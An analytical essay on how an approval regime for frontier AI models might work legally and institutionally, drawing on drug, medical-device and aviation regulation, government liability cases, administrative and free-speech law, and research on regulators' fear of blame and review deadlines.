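In the 1990s, Michigan went further than *Riegel* by giving almost complete immunity to companies that sold FDA-approved drugs. The immunity applied if the company used the required label and had not obtained approval through bribery or false information, according to JD Supra's *Michigan Repeals Pharma Immunity*. *Governor Whitmer Signs Bipartisan Bill to Hold Drug Companies Accountable* (2023), from the governor's office, describes Michigan as the last state to repeal such immunity.

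Michigan's repeal of drug makers' immunity took effect on 13 February 2024. The Michigan Senate Fiscal Agency summarises testimony that the immunity had kept the state's residents and attorneys general out of many national cases against drug companies. Even after the repeal, courts presume that the maker of an approved drug is not liable unless the patient proves otherwise, and state law limits damages for pain and suffering.

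Michigan granted drug companies immunity and its neighbours did not, but even a well-run study comparing them would probably find little effect on safety. A drug company sells the same pill in every state, and only about 3% of Americans live in Michigan, so losing those possible claimants would hardly change how the company designed or tested a drug. The effect on compensation could be large, because a patient in Detroit might get nothing for an injury that earned a patient in Ohio a settlement. If a single state gave immunity to AI developers, its residents would probably lose their claims with little effect on safety, because developers would still be building models for the whole country.

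### Facts that emerge from lawsuits

The best reply to the argument about duplicate deterrence is that lawsuits can reveal things regulators miss. A person who sues can demand internal emails and test results and question employees under oath, which may uncover an engineer's warning that never reached the regulator. Philipson and colleagues partly agree. They write that liability may make up for poor enforcement by the FDA, and that removing liability in those cases could reduce safety.

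But lawsuits are an unreliable source of information. Galasso and Luo report that judges handling mass litigation end nearly 96% of the individual cases before trial, by dismissal or settlement, and settlements can keep damaging documents private. Lawsuits are also slow. If one over a frontier model took seven years, the model would probably be obsolete long before a jury heard about its faults.

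Lawyers also depend on regulators for information. Between 1999 and 2019 the FDA let some manufacturers report device problems to a database hidden from the public, which received 5.8 million reports. Galasso and Luo found that public reports made lawsuits more likely but hidden ones did not. If an AI regulator kept its incident reports secret, victims might still have the right to sue but rarely learn that they had a case.

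### Products that change after approval

Medical devices often change after approval. Galasso and Luo count 888 new applications for full FDA approval between 1995 and 2020, and 38,289 applications in the same period to alter approved devices or the way companies made them, or about 43 for every new application. Evidence from devices therefore has some bearing on other products that change after approval. But a device maker needs the FDA's permission for any change that affects safety, while an AI developer may need to block a new attack within hours.

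The argument for immunity is most convincing for precautions that the regulator examines before release, such as a required number of hours of testing. It is weak for monitoring and repairs after release, because an official who approved a model in March cannot have judged how the developer would respond to an attack in August. Immunity that covered both would remove the legal pressure on developers to be careful after release, when the regulator knows least about their work.

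Lawsuits can also discourage repairs. Device companies told Galasso and Luo that they worried about redesigning a product during litigation, because victims' lawyers might use the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. Delaying a repair would be especially dangerous if an AI developer had just learned of a way around its safeguards. A legislature could forbid courts to treat a quick repair as proof of an earlier defect, while leaving the developer liable if it knew about the weakness and did nothing.

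None of these studies covers a disaster that would bankrupt the company responsible. Merck could afford its Vioxx settlements, so the threat of lawsuits gave it a strong reason to be careful. The evidence from drugs and devices is a poor guide to what immunity would change for a loss of $100 billion. The effect of immunity would depend mainly on whether the regulator had required the right precautions.

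## Who can take an approval decision to court?

Suppose the hospitals in the invented cyberattack learn that the regulator approved the model without running a test that its own statute required. They might sue the regulator as well as the developer, but they would want money, which US law rarely lets people recover from a regulator. A developer whose model was refused could also sue the regulator, as could a campaign group that opposed an approval. Both would want a judge to cancel the decision, and the developer would get a hearing much more easily than the campaign group.

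### Suing the government for damages

Nobody can sue the US government for an injury unless Congress has consented. In the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, Congress accepted liability for harm caused by a federal employee's negligence if a private person would be liable under state law in the same circumstances. The hospitals would therefore have to show that their state would hold a private inspector liable for a careless inspection. They would get no jury and no punitive damages. A hospital in Toronto could not sue under it, because the Supreme Court held in 2004 that the Act excludes injuries suffered abroad, wherever the negligence took place.

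The Act also excludes any claim based on a "discretionary function", even if the official abused that discretion. Congress did not want judges to second-guess policy decisions through injury claims. Two Supreme Court cases show when this exception protects an agency that approves products.

In July 1973 a fire broke out in a rear lavatory of a Boeing 707 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The pilots landed the plane, but smoke and toxic gases killed 124 of the 135 people on board. The airline, Varig, and many of the families sued the government. They claimed officials had certified the 707's design in 1958 even though its towel bin broke a rule on containing fires. Nothing in the record suggested that any official had looked at the bin.

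Officials checked only samples of each manufacturer's work. The FAA had fewer than 400 engineers, and one manufacturer estimated that an application for a new wide-body aircraft would include about 300,000 drawings and changes. In *United States v. Varig Airlines*, Chief Justice Warren Burger (1984) wrote for a unanimous court that the FAA had a duty to promote air safety, "not to insure it". He reasoned that the FAA had made a policy choice about how to use its limited staff, and that inspectors exercised the same kind of judgement when they decided what to check, so the exception barred the claims.

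According to the law firm Kreindler, crash victims cannot hold the FAA liable for design mistakes but can sue the manufacturer. This helps explain why the families of the 737 MAX victims got their compensation from Boeing.

Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a claim in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). Kevan Berkovitz was two months old when he took Orimune, an oral polio vaccine, in May 1979. Within a month he had caught polio from it, which left him almost completely paralysed. His family settled with the manufacturer and also sued the government, which had licensed the vaccine and approved the release of the batch that contained his dose. The court unanimously rejected the government's argument that the exception covered everything regulators do.

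Under *Berkovitz*, the exception does not apply when a statute, regulation or agency policy prescribes exactly what the official must do, because the official then has no discretion. An official's choice is protected only if it involved public policy, such as how to divide a limited budget. *United States v. Gaubert* (1991) later made the policy requirement easier for the government to meet. The government needs to show only that the decision was open to policy reasoning, even if the official did none.

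Federal law let officials license a vaccine only after they had received the manufacturer's test data, examined the product and determined that it met the safety standards. The Berkovitz family could therefore sue if officials had skipped any of those steps, or had found that the vaccine did not meet the standards and licensed it anyway. If officials had followed the procedure but wrongly concluded that the vaccine met the standards, the claim would depend on whether the standards left room for policy judgement. The Supreme Court left that question to the trial judge.

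The regulations gave officials more freedom over individual batches, but the family claimed that the agency had adopted a policy of testing every batch and blocking any that failed. If so, its staff had no discretion to release a batch that failed. In 1993 a federal appeals court upheld the government's liability in other Orimune cases because officials had not followed the vaccine regulations.

### How a checklist exposes an agency

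The table applies these cases to an invented AI regulator.

| What the law says | What officials do | Does the exception protect the government? |
|---|---|---|
| Officials must receive cyberattack test results before approving | They approve without the results | No |
| Officials may approve only a model that meets the standard | They find that it fails and approve it anyway | No |
| The model must score below a fixed limit | They misread the score | Probably not |
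| Safeguards must be "adequate" in the agency's judgement | They wrongly decide that the safeguards are adequate | Probably |
| The agency decides how much of the developer's work to check | They check a sample and miss the flaw | Yes |

Detailed rules can therefore expose an agency to more claims than open-ended ones. Suppose a statute required experts to spend 500 hours trying to defeat a model's safeguards, and officials approved the model after 300. The hospitals could sue over the missing 200 hours. If the statute instead required "such testing as the agency considers appropriate", a court would probably treat 300 hours, or even 30, as a policy choice. A binding 500-hour requirement in the agency's own manual could expose it to the same claim as one in the statute. Officials who wanted to avoid lawsuits would have a reason to keep their procedures vague, although precise tests make an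 approval easier to defend on the evidence.

To win, the hospitals would have to show both that officials skipped a step and that the remaining 200 hours would probably have revealed the weakness and led officials to refuse the model or require stronger safeguards.

They would also need to word their claim carefully, because the Act excludes claims arising from misrepresentation. In *Varig*, the government argued that the victims were really complaining about false statements in the aircraft's certificates, and Burger did not decide the point. A hospital that said it had trusted the official approval could face the same argument. *Berkovitz* also left open whether victims can sue over a failure to revoke a licence, which could matter a lot for a model whose dangers emerge after release.

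### Why officials rarely pay personally

In *Westfall v. Erwin*, decided in January 1988, the Supreme Court held that federal employees were immune from ordinary injury claims only for discretionary acts. Later that year, Congress overturned that rule with a law that makes the government the defendant in place of an employee who was acting within the scope of the job. The employee remains protected even if the discretionary function exception defeats the claim against the government, so the developer may be the only party a victim can still sue.

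This protection does not cover claims that an official violated the Constitution. But the Supreme Court has become very reluctant to allow such claims for damages in new settings, and a careless safety review would seldom violate the Constitution. An official who takes a bribe to approve a model can go to prison, but an honest reviewer who misses a flaw has almost no personal legal risk.

### Regulators in English and French courts

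English courts ask whether the inspector owed a duty of care to the person suing. In *Philcox v. Civil Aviation Authority* (1995), the owner of a crashed aircraft sued the regulator for certifying the aircraft as airworthy. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim because the regulator's inspections were meant to protect the public from owners who neglected their aircraft, not to protect the owners.

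In *Perrett v. Collins* (1998), the claimant was a passenger hurt when a light aircraft crashed on a test flight. Collins had built the aircraft from a kit and fitted a gearbox that did not suit its propeller. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector who had certified the aircraft, and the flying association he acted for, owed Perrett a duty of care.

A developer that blamed the regulator for approving the developer's faulty model would be in a position much like that of the owner in *Philcox*. A patient in a hospital that a criminal attacked with the model would have more in common with Perrett. But the inspector in *Perrett* knew that his certificate would allow a particular aircraft to carry people, whereas a model approved by an AI regulator could have millions of potential victims. The criminal would also have caused the patient's harm, and English courts are generally reluctant to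 make a public body pay for failing to stop someone else from causing harm. The defendants in *Perrett* were also not part of the government, so the ruling may matter more to private certifiers.

French courts can convict a regulator of a crime. From 1976 to 2009, Servier sold Mediator, a diabetes drug that doctors often prescribed for weight loss. It damaged patients' heart valves, and estimates of the deaths range from about 500 to 2,000. In March 2021 a Paris court convicted Servier of aggravated deception and manslaughter. The court also convicted the French medicines agency of manslaughter and causing injury through negligence, and fined it €303,000. French law exempts the state from criminal liability, but not separate public bodies such as the agency.

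The French drug agency's offence was leaving Mediator on sale despite years of warnings. France's highest administrative court had already ruled in 2016 that the state could owe patients compensation for failing to withdraw the drug from July 1999 onward. Under similar law, an AI regulator might face more legal risk after a model's release than when it approved the model, because outsiders would keep sending it evidence of new dangers.

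### A developer that is refused

Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, a developer can ask a court to set aside an agency's final decision as "arbitrary and capricious". In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how an AI licensing law would fare in court. They favour approval regulation, and advise the agency to base its criteria on evidence, apply them consistently and explain why a model failed. If the agency refused one model for writing a browser attack but approved another that could write the same attack, it would need to justify the difference.

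Judges usually defer to an agency's technical predictions. But since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), they decide for themselves what powers a statute gives the agency. They also expect Congress to give clear authorization before an agency takes on a question of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency can license frontier models in general. They think a president who tried to do so under the Defense Production Act, a law meant to secure supplies, would be at high risk of losing in court.

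Even a developer that won would usually get a new decision rather than an approval, because the court would send the case back to the agency, which could refuse again for better reasons. The Administrative Procedure Act provides no damages for sales lost in the meantime. A court can order an agency to stop delaying, but judges tend to tolerate delay unless Congress has set a deadline.

An agency would need to follow stricter procedures to withdraw an approval than to refuse one, because the developer would be losing something it already had. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia had to give an uninsured driver a hearing before suspending his licence after an accident. Mark and Scher think an AI developer might have a similar right to a hearing before losing its approval, except in an emergency. Courts have long let officials seize diseased food, for example, before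 hearing from its owner. Mark and Scher also suggest that licences should expire unless renewed, so that developers cannot claim an indefinite right to sell a model.

Rulemaking procedure would also slow changes to the tests. White House officials can take up to 90 days to review a significant proposed rule, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a review of the final version can take another 90 days. These steps alone could take 210 to 240 days, longer than the time between some frontier model releases. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from much of this process. That would let the regulator update its tests faster, but it could remove the comment period, when outsiders can object.

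### Outsiders who object to an approval

A campaign group that thinks an approval was wrong can sue only if it has "standing", which means that the decision caused it a concrete injury that a court could remedy. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously denied standing to doctors who objected to the FDA's looser rules for the abortion drug mifepristone but did not prescribe it themselves. A hospital that feared an attack would also struggle to show standing, because its injury would depend on what unknown criminals chose to do. A rival developer might find it easier to prove a loss, but its reasons for suing would have little to do with public safety.

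Congress can give outsiders a role in an agency's proceedings. People who live near a planned reactor, for example, can ask the NRC for a hearing. But in *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court held that Texas and a local landowner could not challenge a licence to store nuclear waste, because neither had been a party to the licensing proceeding. An AI statute would need to state who could join a proceeding and how they could see evidence that the developer considered secret.

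Outsiders would have even less chance in court if the law only let officials block models. *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) established that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, so a hospital would probably have nothing to challenge if officials left a dangerous model on sale. An approval would at least give the hospital a dated decision to challenge, with a file of evidence behind it.

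### Pressure without a formal decision

In June 1979, after a crash, the FAA banned all DC-10s from US airspace, including those registered abroad. Foreign airlines sued, and the court ruled on their case even though the FAA had lifted the ban after five weeks. In *British Caledonian Airways v. Bond* (1981), it held that the FAA had broken an international agreement to recognise other countries' certificates. The FAA had published a formal order, so the airlines could show exactly what it had done and what powers it had claimed. Developers have fewer ways to challenge export controls like the Fable 5 directive, because the export-control statute excludes ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act. They can mainly claim that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers.

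Informal requests are harder to challenge. Courts normally review an agency's final action, and a telephone call asking a company to wait may not count as one. The company may also not want to sue because it wants to stay on good terms with officials. If a customer sued instead, it would have to prove that government pressure caused the delay. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users failed to show that government pressure caused platforms to remove posts, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for removing them. OpenAI also had its own reasons for limiting access to GPT-5.6.

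A developer has a better case when it can show that officials punished it for criticising them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to let the government use its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance. Anthropic sued on 9 March 2026. Judge Rita Lin provisionally ruled in its favour by the end of the month, according to Reason's *Government Actions Against Anthropic Are 'Classic First Amendment Retaliation'* (2026).

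She confirmed that view in her full ruling on 27 August. Daily Journal's *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety refusals* (2026) reports that she also found the government had denied Anthropic a fair process before penalising it. She ruled that Hegseth's directive also violated administrative law, but rejected that claim against agencies whose actions were still tentative.

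The ruling shows that a court can act within weeks when officials make their motives plain. Lin relied heavily on what the officials said and did at the time. If a regulator delayed a model to punish its developer but gave only technical reasons, the developer would have much less evidence of that motive.

### Would licensing models restrict speech?

The First Amendment makes it very difficult for the US government to require permission before someone speaks or publishes. Courts call such a requirement a prior restraint. No US court has decided whether requiring approval for frontier models would be a prior restraint, because no statute requires such approval.

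Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, because engineers write them and discuss them with one another. They doubt that it protects the weights, which only a machine can use. They rely partly on the *Bernstein* case of the 1990s, in which a mathematician challenged a rule requiring him to get a licence to export an encryption program. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with him over source code that people can read, but did not extend its ruling to code meant only for machines. The decision is not a binding precedent.

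They also expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues for protecting AI outputs even in disturbing cases: "We protect speech precisely because it is powerful." But the Florida judge who let claims against Character.AI proceed was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

A licensing law could survive even if models counted as speech. Mark and Scher say it would need clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court and a rule that the government must justify any refusal. The last condition conflicts with FDA-style approval, in which the company carries the burden of proof. An AI law that copied the FDA's approach would be vulnerable if a court thought officials were judging the content of models' outputs. It would be much safer if the court considered its tests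 content-neutral, because the government would not need to meet those four conditions and the law would face less demanding constitutional scrutiny.

The answer could depend on the danger. If officials test whether a model can break into a network, they are examining what software does, and courts have often upheld controls on software for that reason. If they test whether it will explain how to make a biological weapon, a court might say they are restricting information. The government would then have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

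Mark and Scher think preventing biological attacks could meet that standard. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban legal training for designated terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes. But they expect some judges to find the danger of losing control of an AI system too speculative. Their argument would not justify a regulator refusing a model because of its political opinions.

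The 2026 rulings help only indirectly. xAI challenged a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing partly that the state wanted to influence the views xAI's models express. In March a federal judge refused to suspend the law and criticized the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). Excerpts in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) show that he treated the summaries as commercial speech, which gets less protection, and doubted that the law was aimed at model outputs. xAI appealed, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*.

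xAI's defeat is weak evidence that a licensing law would survive, because making a company publish facts is different from stopping it from releasing a model. Relying on disclosure instead of approval would not avoid free-speech lawsuits either. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) warns that state disclosure laws may violate the First Amendment. The Anthropic ruling doesn't settle the matter, because Lin found that the government had punished the company for its own criticism, not for anything its models wrote.

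### What an agency stands to lose

A US regulator with the power to approve models would probably have to defend its decisions in court far more often than it had to pay damages for them. Developers could challenge refusals, and if the agency lost, it would usually have to spend staff time on a new review. Victims would rarely win damages, and their best chance would be to prove that officials had skipped a step the law required. Even then, the money would normally come from the Judgment Fund, a permanent Treasury account, rather than the agency's budget. In the unlikely event that the hospitals recovered their full $2 billion, taxpayers would pay it, and the officials who signed the approval would not be personally liable.

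The officials face more political risk than legal risk, because a congressional committee can hold hearings on a lawful approval without having to prove that anyone was negligent.

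## How does fear of blame shape approval decisions?

Suppose an official approves a model, and criminals use it to attack a hospital, killing patients. The official signed the approval, so a congressional committee will know whom to question. Now suppose the official instead refuses the model, which would have been safe enough. The hospital's security staff could have used it to find a flaw, but without it they miss the flaw, and criminals exploit it a year later. The same patients die, but people blame the criminals or the hospital, and probably nobody thinks of the refusal.

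*A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from the libertarian think tank FEE, argues that newspapers can write about some of the victims when the FDA approves a bad drug, but the people who die because it fails to approve a good one lie in an "invisible graveyard". An official who cares about both groups may still protect the visible one first.

### When should an official say yes?

Let p be the probability that a model would prove harmful if released, H the loss from a false approval and D the loss from a false refusal. Approving the model has an expected loss of pH. Refusing it has an expected loss of (1 − p)D, because people miss out on a safe model only if the model would have been safe. Approval is the better choice when

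pH < (1 − p)D, or p < D/(H + D).

If society would lose 100 from a false approval and 10 from a false refusal, officials should approve a model only when its risk of harm is below 10/110, or about 9%. But an official who expects 100 units of blame for harm and only 1 for delay, and who wants to minimize blame, will approve only when the risk is below 1/101, or about 1%. If a model has a 5% risk, society expects to lose 5 from approval and 9.5 from refusal, so approval is better. The official expects 5 units of blame for approving and 0.95 for refusing, and so refuses.

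The same formula shows what happens when the pressure changes. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Whose losses count | Loss from a false approval | Loss from a false refusal | Approve if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| An official who fears a hearing about harm | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| An official whom the president may dismiss for delay | 100 | 50 | 33% |
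| An official who expects to leave before any harm appears | 25 | 10 | 29% |

Fear of blame changes a decision only if the evidence leaves a model's risk between the two thresholds. In the earlier testing example, 0.2% of the models that passed and 27% of those that the test flagged were dangerous, so society and the fearful official would both approve the first group and reject the second. But when dangerous models were more common, 2.6% of those that passed were dangerous, and the official would reject them even though society would approve them. Better tests can therefore reduce the damage from fear of blame even if officials remain just as fearful.

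### Harm by action and harm by inaction

Officials may also have omission bias, the common human tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people whether they would vaccinate a child against a deadly disease if the vaccine could also kill. Many were reluctant even when the disease was much more likely than the vaccine to kill the child. In a related experiment by Baron and other colleagues, participants considered a tennis player who wanted his rival to eat a dish that would make him ill. Many thought it worse for the player to recommend the dish than to stay silent while the rival ordered it, although the intention and the result were the same.

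Other psychologists have argued that the wording of the original vaccine questions exaggerated the effect. The participants were also imagining a single choice, whereas a regulator makes similar decisions repeatedly and can consult statistics and colleagues. The experiments are better evidence about how the public would judge an official than about how a trained official would decide.

Omission bias favours refusal under approval regulation but release under a non-objection rule, because each is what happens if the official does nothing.

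### Is the FDA too cautious?

If the FDA feared false approvals too much, we would expect its standard of proof to be stricter than patients' interests justify. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) compared the usual standard, which gives an ineffective drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing a trial, with the one that would harm patients least. They calculated that the least harmful limit was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which makes the usual standard too strict, but between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer, which makes it too lax.

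The calculation weighs the side effects of a useless drug against the harm of going without an effective one. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, an earlier version of the study, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) scored the severity of each disease from 0 to 1 by combining deaths and disability among people who had it. The side effects of medical treatment scored 0.07 on the same scale.

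| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

These scores also fit the threshold formula. For pancreatic cancer, H is 0.07 and D is 0.71, so a regulator should approve a drug unless the chance that it is useless, given the trial results, is more than 91%. For prostate cancer, the limit is about 42%. The limit is higher for pancreatic cancer because a patient who will probably die within months has little to lose by trying a drug that is unlikely to work.

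The 2.5% standard was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases in the earlier version and too lax for the other five. Fear of false approvals could explain why it was too strict for the 20, but not why it was too lax for the five. The pattern looks more like the result of using one number for very different diseases. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that medicine borrowed the number from other industries, particularly manufacturing. They assume that, before its trial, every new drug has an even chance of working. They count only effects on health, leaving out what patients would spend on useless drugs and the weaker incentive for companies to develop good ones.

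The pancreatic cancer result is a poor argument for tolerating more risk from frontier models, because a dying patient can choose to take an uncertain drug, while a patient in a hospital under attack has not agreed to anyone's use of a model. The study does support setting different thresholds for different releases. For example, a regulator could reasonably accept weaker evidence for a trial with a few hospital security teams than for publishing a model's weights.

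### A regulator that protects its reputation

Carpenter (2004) argues in *Protection without Capture* that agencies are cautious because they want to protect their reputations. An agency known for protecting the public can more easily win powers from Congress, recruit good staff and survive political attacks. The FDA gained new authority in 1962 partly because it had not approved thalidomide. Approving a dangerous product damages an agency's reputation, and withdrawing the product later does not fully repair it, so the agency treats approval as very hard to reverse.

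In Carpenter's mathematical model, the agency knows how well a drug works but must learn how dangerous it is by watching trials. The harm it has observed by time t is

X(t) = μt + σz(t).

Here μ is the drug's true rate of harm, z(t) is random variation with variance t, and σ scales that variation. The agency can estimate μ by dividing the observed harm by the elapsed time t, which leaves a typical error of σ/√t. If the error is 10 after one month, it is 5 after four months and 2.5 after sixteen, so the three months after the first remove twice as much error as the next twelve.

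An agency in this position should wait to approve a drug until its benefits seem to exceed its dangers by more than the value of what the agency could still learn. Some delay is therefore sensible even for an agency that doesn't fear blame, so a slow review is not by itself evidence of that fear. Companies and organised patients, such as people with AIDS, also put political pressure on agencies that delay.

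Caution can also do harm that doesn't appear in any review file. Carpenter acknowledges that companies develop fewer drugs, and more slowly, when an agency becomes stricter. An AI company might likewise abandon a useful product because it expected a refusal, and officials would never see an application.

### Favouring large companies without being captured

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency serves the companies it regulates instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued that researchers should infer a regulation's real purpose from who benefits. By that reasoning, if large companies get faster approvals, they have probably captured the agency.

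Carpenter shows that the same pattern can arise when no company has political influence. An agency knows more about a company that has submitted many products, so it decides sooner. In the model, a company can keep this advantage even if its safety record is below average, because the agency knows what to expect. The first drug for a disease also gets a faster decision than later ones, even when the later ones are better, because patients without a treatment press harder for approval.

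Data on real drugs fit this account. Carpenter cites a study of drugs approved from 1990 to 1992, which found shorter reviews for companies that had more employees, spent more on research and had submitted more applications. But regulatory capture would lead to much the same result.

An AI regulator would probably show a similar pattern. CAISI's staff already know the five leading US developers, so a sixth company might wait longer for approval even if everyone acted honestly. That delay would still hurt competition, and new companies have less money to survive it. Investigators would need evidence about the decisions themselves to show capture. Such evidence could include managers overruling their engineers to help a manufacturer, as some FAA managers did for Boeing.

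### What deadlines did to drug reviews

In 1992 Congress gave the FDA a financial reason to avoid delay. Drug companies began to pay fees for reviews, and in return the agency promised to decide 90% of applications by a deadline. By 2008 the fees covered about half of the $680 million that the FDA spent reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. If the agency missed its targets, it risked losing money for staff.

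In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) explain why deadlines can distort an agency's decisions. A missed deadline is easy to see and can quickly lead to budget cuts, while a poor decision is harder to detect and may not hurt the agency for years. Using data on drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, they found that approvals clustered as deadlines arrived. Priority drugs had a six-month deadline, and one still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth.

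In a March 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Carpenter and two other colleagues had already examined whether those last-minute approvals were less safe. Of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline, 14% later received a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3% of the others. According to In Vivo Blog's *FDA's Roadside Bombs and Insurgents* (2008), Douglas Throckmorton, a senior FDA official, said the agency had tried to confirm the numbers and could not.

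That July, Carpenter admitted that the study had missed four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's own records had missed many too. He published his data and a 151-page memo. KFF Health News reports that in the corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had serious problems, compared with 5% of the other 226. The corrections shrank the gap from nearly fivefold to threefold. That gap depended on only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few disputed warnings could noticeably change it.

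The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and controlled for the disease, the year, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that this analysis omitted obvious explanations and used data with clear errors. When they corrected both, the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had a professional interest in the answer, and Carpenter had an interest in defending his earlier result.

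Longer reviews for difficult drugs don't easily explain the pattern, because the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, which had taken even longer. There is strong evidence that deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs, but the evidence on whether they made those approvals less safe is contested. Carpenter and colleagues accept that deadlines may have helped patients overall by getting good drugs to them sooner.

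The 2012 study left out drugs that the FDA didn't approve. An agency can meet its deadline by refusing a drug, which sends the work back to the company and carries much less risk to the agency's reputation than approving it. A deadline for an AI regulator could produce hasty refusals as well as hasty approvals, and the refusals would be harder to find afterwards.

### Presidents and rival states

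Presidents can press an agency more directly than Congress did with its deadlines. In August 2020, President Trump accused FDA staff of delaying vaccines and treatments until after the November election. The next day the agency authorised emergency use of blood plasma from recovered covid-19 patients. It had already been considering the treatment, so the timing does not prove that it gave in to pressure. The FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, exaggerated the benefit and then apologised. Large trials later found that plasma did not reduce deaths among hospital patients overall.

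Despite objections from the White House, the agency asked vaccine manufacturers that autumn for about two months of safety data after the final dose, which made authorisation before the election practically impossible. A public standard gave officials something to defend, and approving an unsafe vaccine for healthy people would have badly damaged the reputation that Carpenter describes. A new AI regulator would have no such reputation to protect, and its head might reasonably fear dismissal, particularly after Trump dismissed a member of the NRC in 2025.

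Competition with another country can also raise an official's threshold. If refusing a model might leave the United States behind China, D could rise from 10 to 50, and the threshold from 9% to 33%. If that loss is real, society's threshold rises too, and the official is right to accept more risk. If the official only fears being called weak on China, society's threshold stays at 9%, and the official wrongly approves models with risks between 9% and 33%. To tell these cases apart, officials would have to specify what the delay would let China do. A two-week delay to a consumer chatbot would probably change very little.

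### Who takes the blame after an approval?

Without an approval system, the developer alone decides whether to release a model. If a regulator must also approve the release, the developer can say after a disaster that its model passed every test the government set, and the regulator can say that it relied on what the developer disclosed. If a private certifier checked the tests, both can blame the certifier too.

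An experiment by the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher suggests that a developer could shed blame by letting a regulator make the final decision. Some participants could divide money fairly or selfishly, or hand the decision to another player. When the other player chose the selfish division, those who lost out punished that player much more than the one who had handed over the choice. However, the participants were playing for small sums, and nobody could hide information.

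A developer has a reason to send the regulator everything, including a worrying result on page 9,000 of the application, so it can later say officials knew. Officials have a reason to demand signed statements that the developer has disclosed every danger, even if they lack the staff to check. Both would then have records to show an investigator, but the worrying result might still go unread. The regulator could reduce this risk by making developers put their worst results in a short summary and naming the reviewer who must respond to each one.

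When a developer hides a problem from the regulator, blame shifts back to the developer. After the 737 MAX crashes, prosecutors charged Boeing with deceiving the FAA, though the agency still faced criticism in Congress. An AI developer that hid a way around its model's safeguards would likewise lose its best excuse, that the regulator had approved the model. The regulator's own excuse, that it was deceived, would be weaker if its staff could have found the problem with an ordinary test.

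### Does the prospect of catastrophe justify caution?

If a model could cause a catastrophe, a very low threshold for refusal can be correct. Suppose the loss from a false approval is 10,000 instead of 100, while the loss from a false refusal remains 10. Society's threshold falls to about 0.1%. Refusing a model with a 1% risk would then serve the public interest, even if the official only wanted to avoid a hearing.

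Fear of blame may even be too weak in such a case. An official can lose a job and a reputation only once, so the personal loss may be about the same whether an attack kills 100 people or a million. An official who still expects 100 units of blame for harm and 1 for delay would approve models with risks up to 1%, including those between 0.1% and 1% that society should refuse. A developer's incentives are too weak for a similar reason when a disaster would cost more than the company owns.

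But the possibility of a huge loss does not justify refusing every model. With a loss of 10,000 and a risk of one in a million, the expected harm is only 0.01, far less than the 10 that society loses by going without a safe model. The loss from refusal can also be much larger. If hospitals and power companies urgently need the model to repair their systems, D might be 1,000, which would bring the threshold back to about 9%. H should include only the harm that a refusal would prevent, which may be small if criminals can already download a model that is nearly as good.

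These calculations require an estimate of p, which Carpenter warns may be impossible to make for some harms from frontier AI. If experts' estimates range from 0.01% to 1% and the threshold is 0.1%, the regulator cannot use the formula to decide what to do.

In that situation, the regulator needs to consider whether it could reverse an approval and what it would learn by waiting. A small, closely watched release on the developer's own servers may be a reasonable way to learn more, because the regulator can still end it. The regulator should be much more reluctant to let a developer publish weights. Delay is easier to justify if the regulator can name a test that will finish next month and might change its decision. If no result would persuade it to approve, waiting for more evidence is effectively a refusal.

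## Why might a regulator avoid approving, and avoid knowing?

In July 2026, after a source described a government "green light" for the wide release of GPT-5.6, a White House official disputed that anyone had approved it. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

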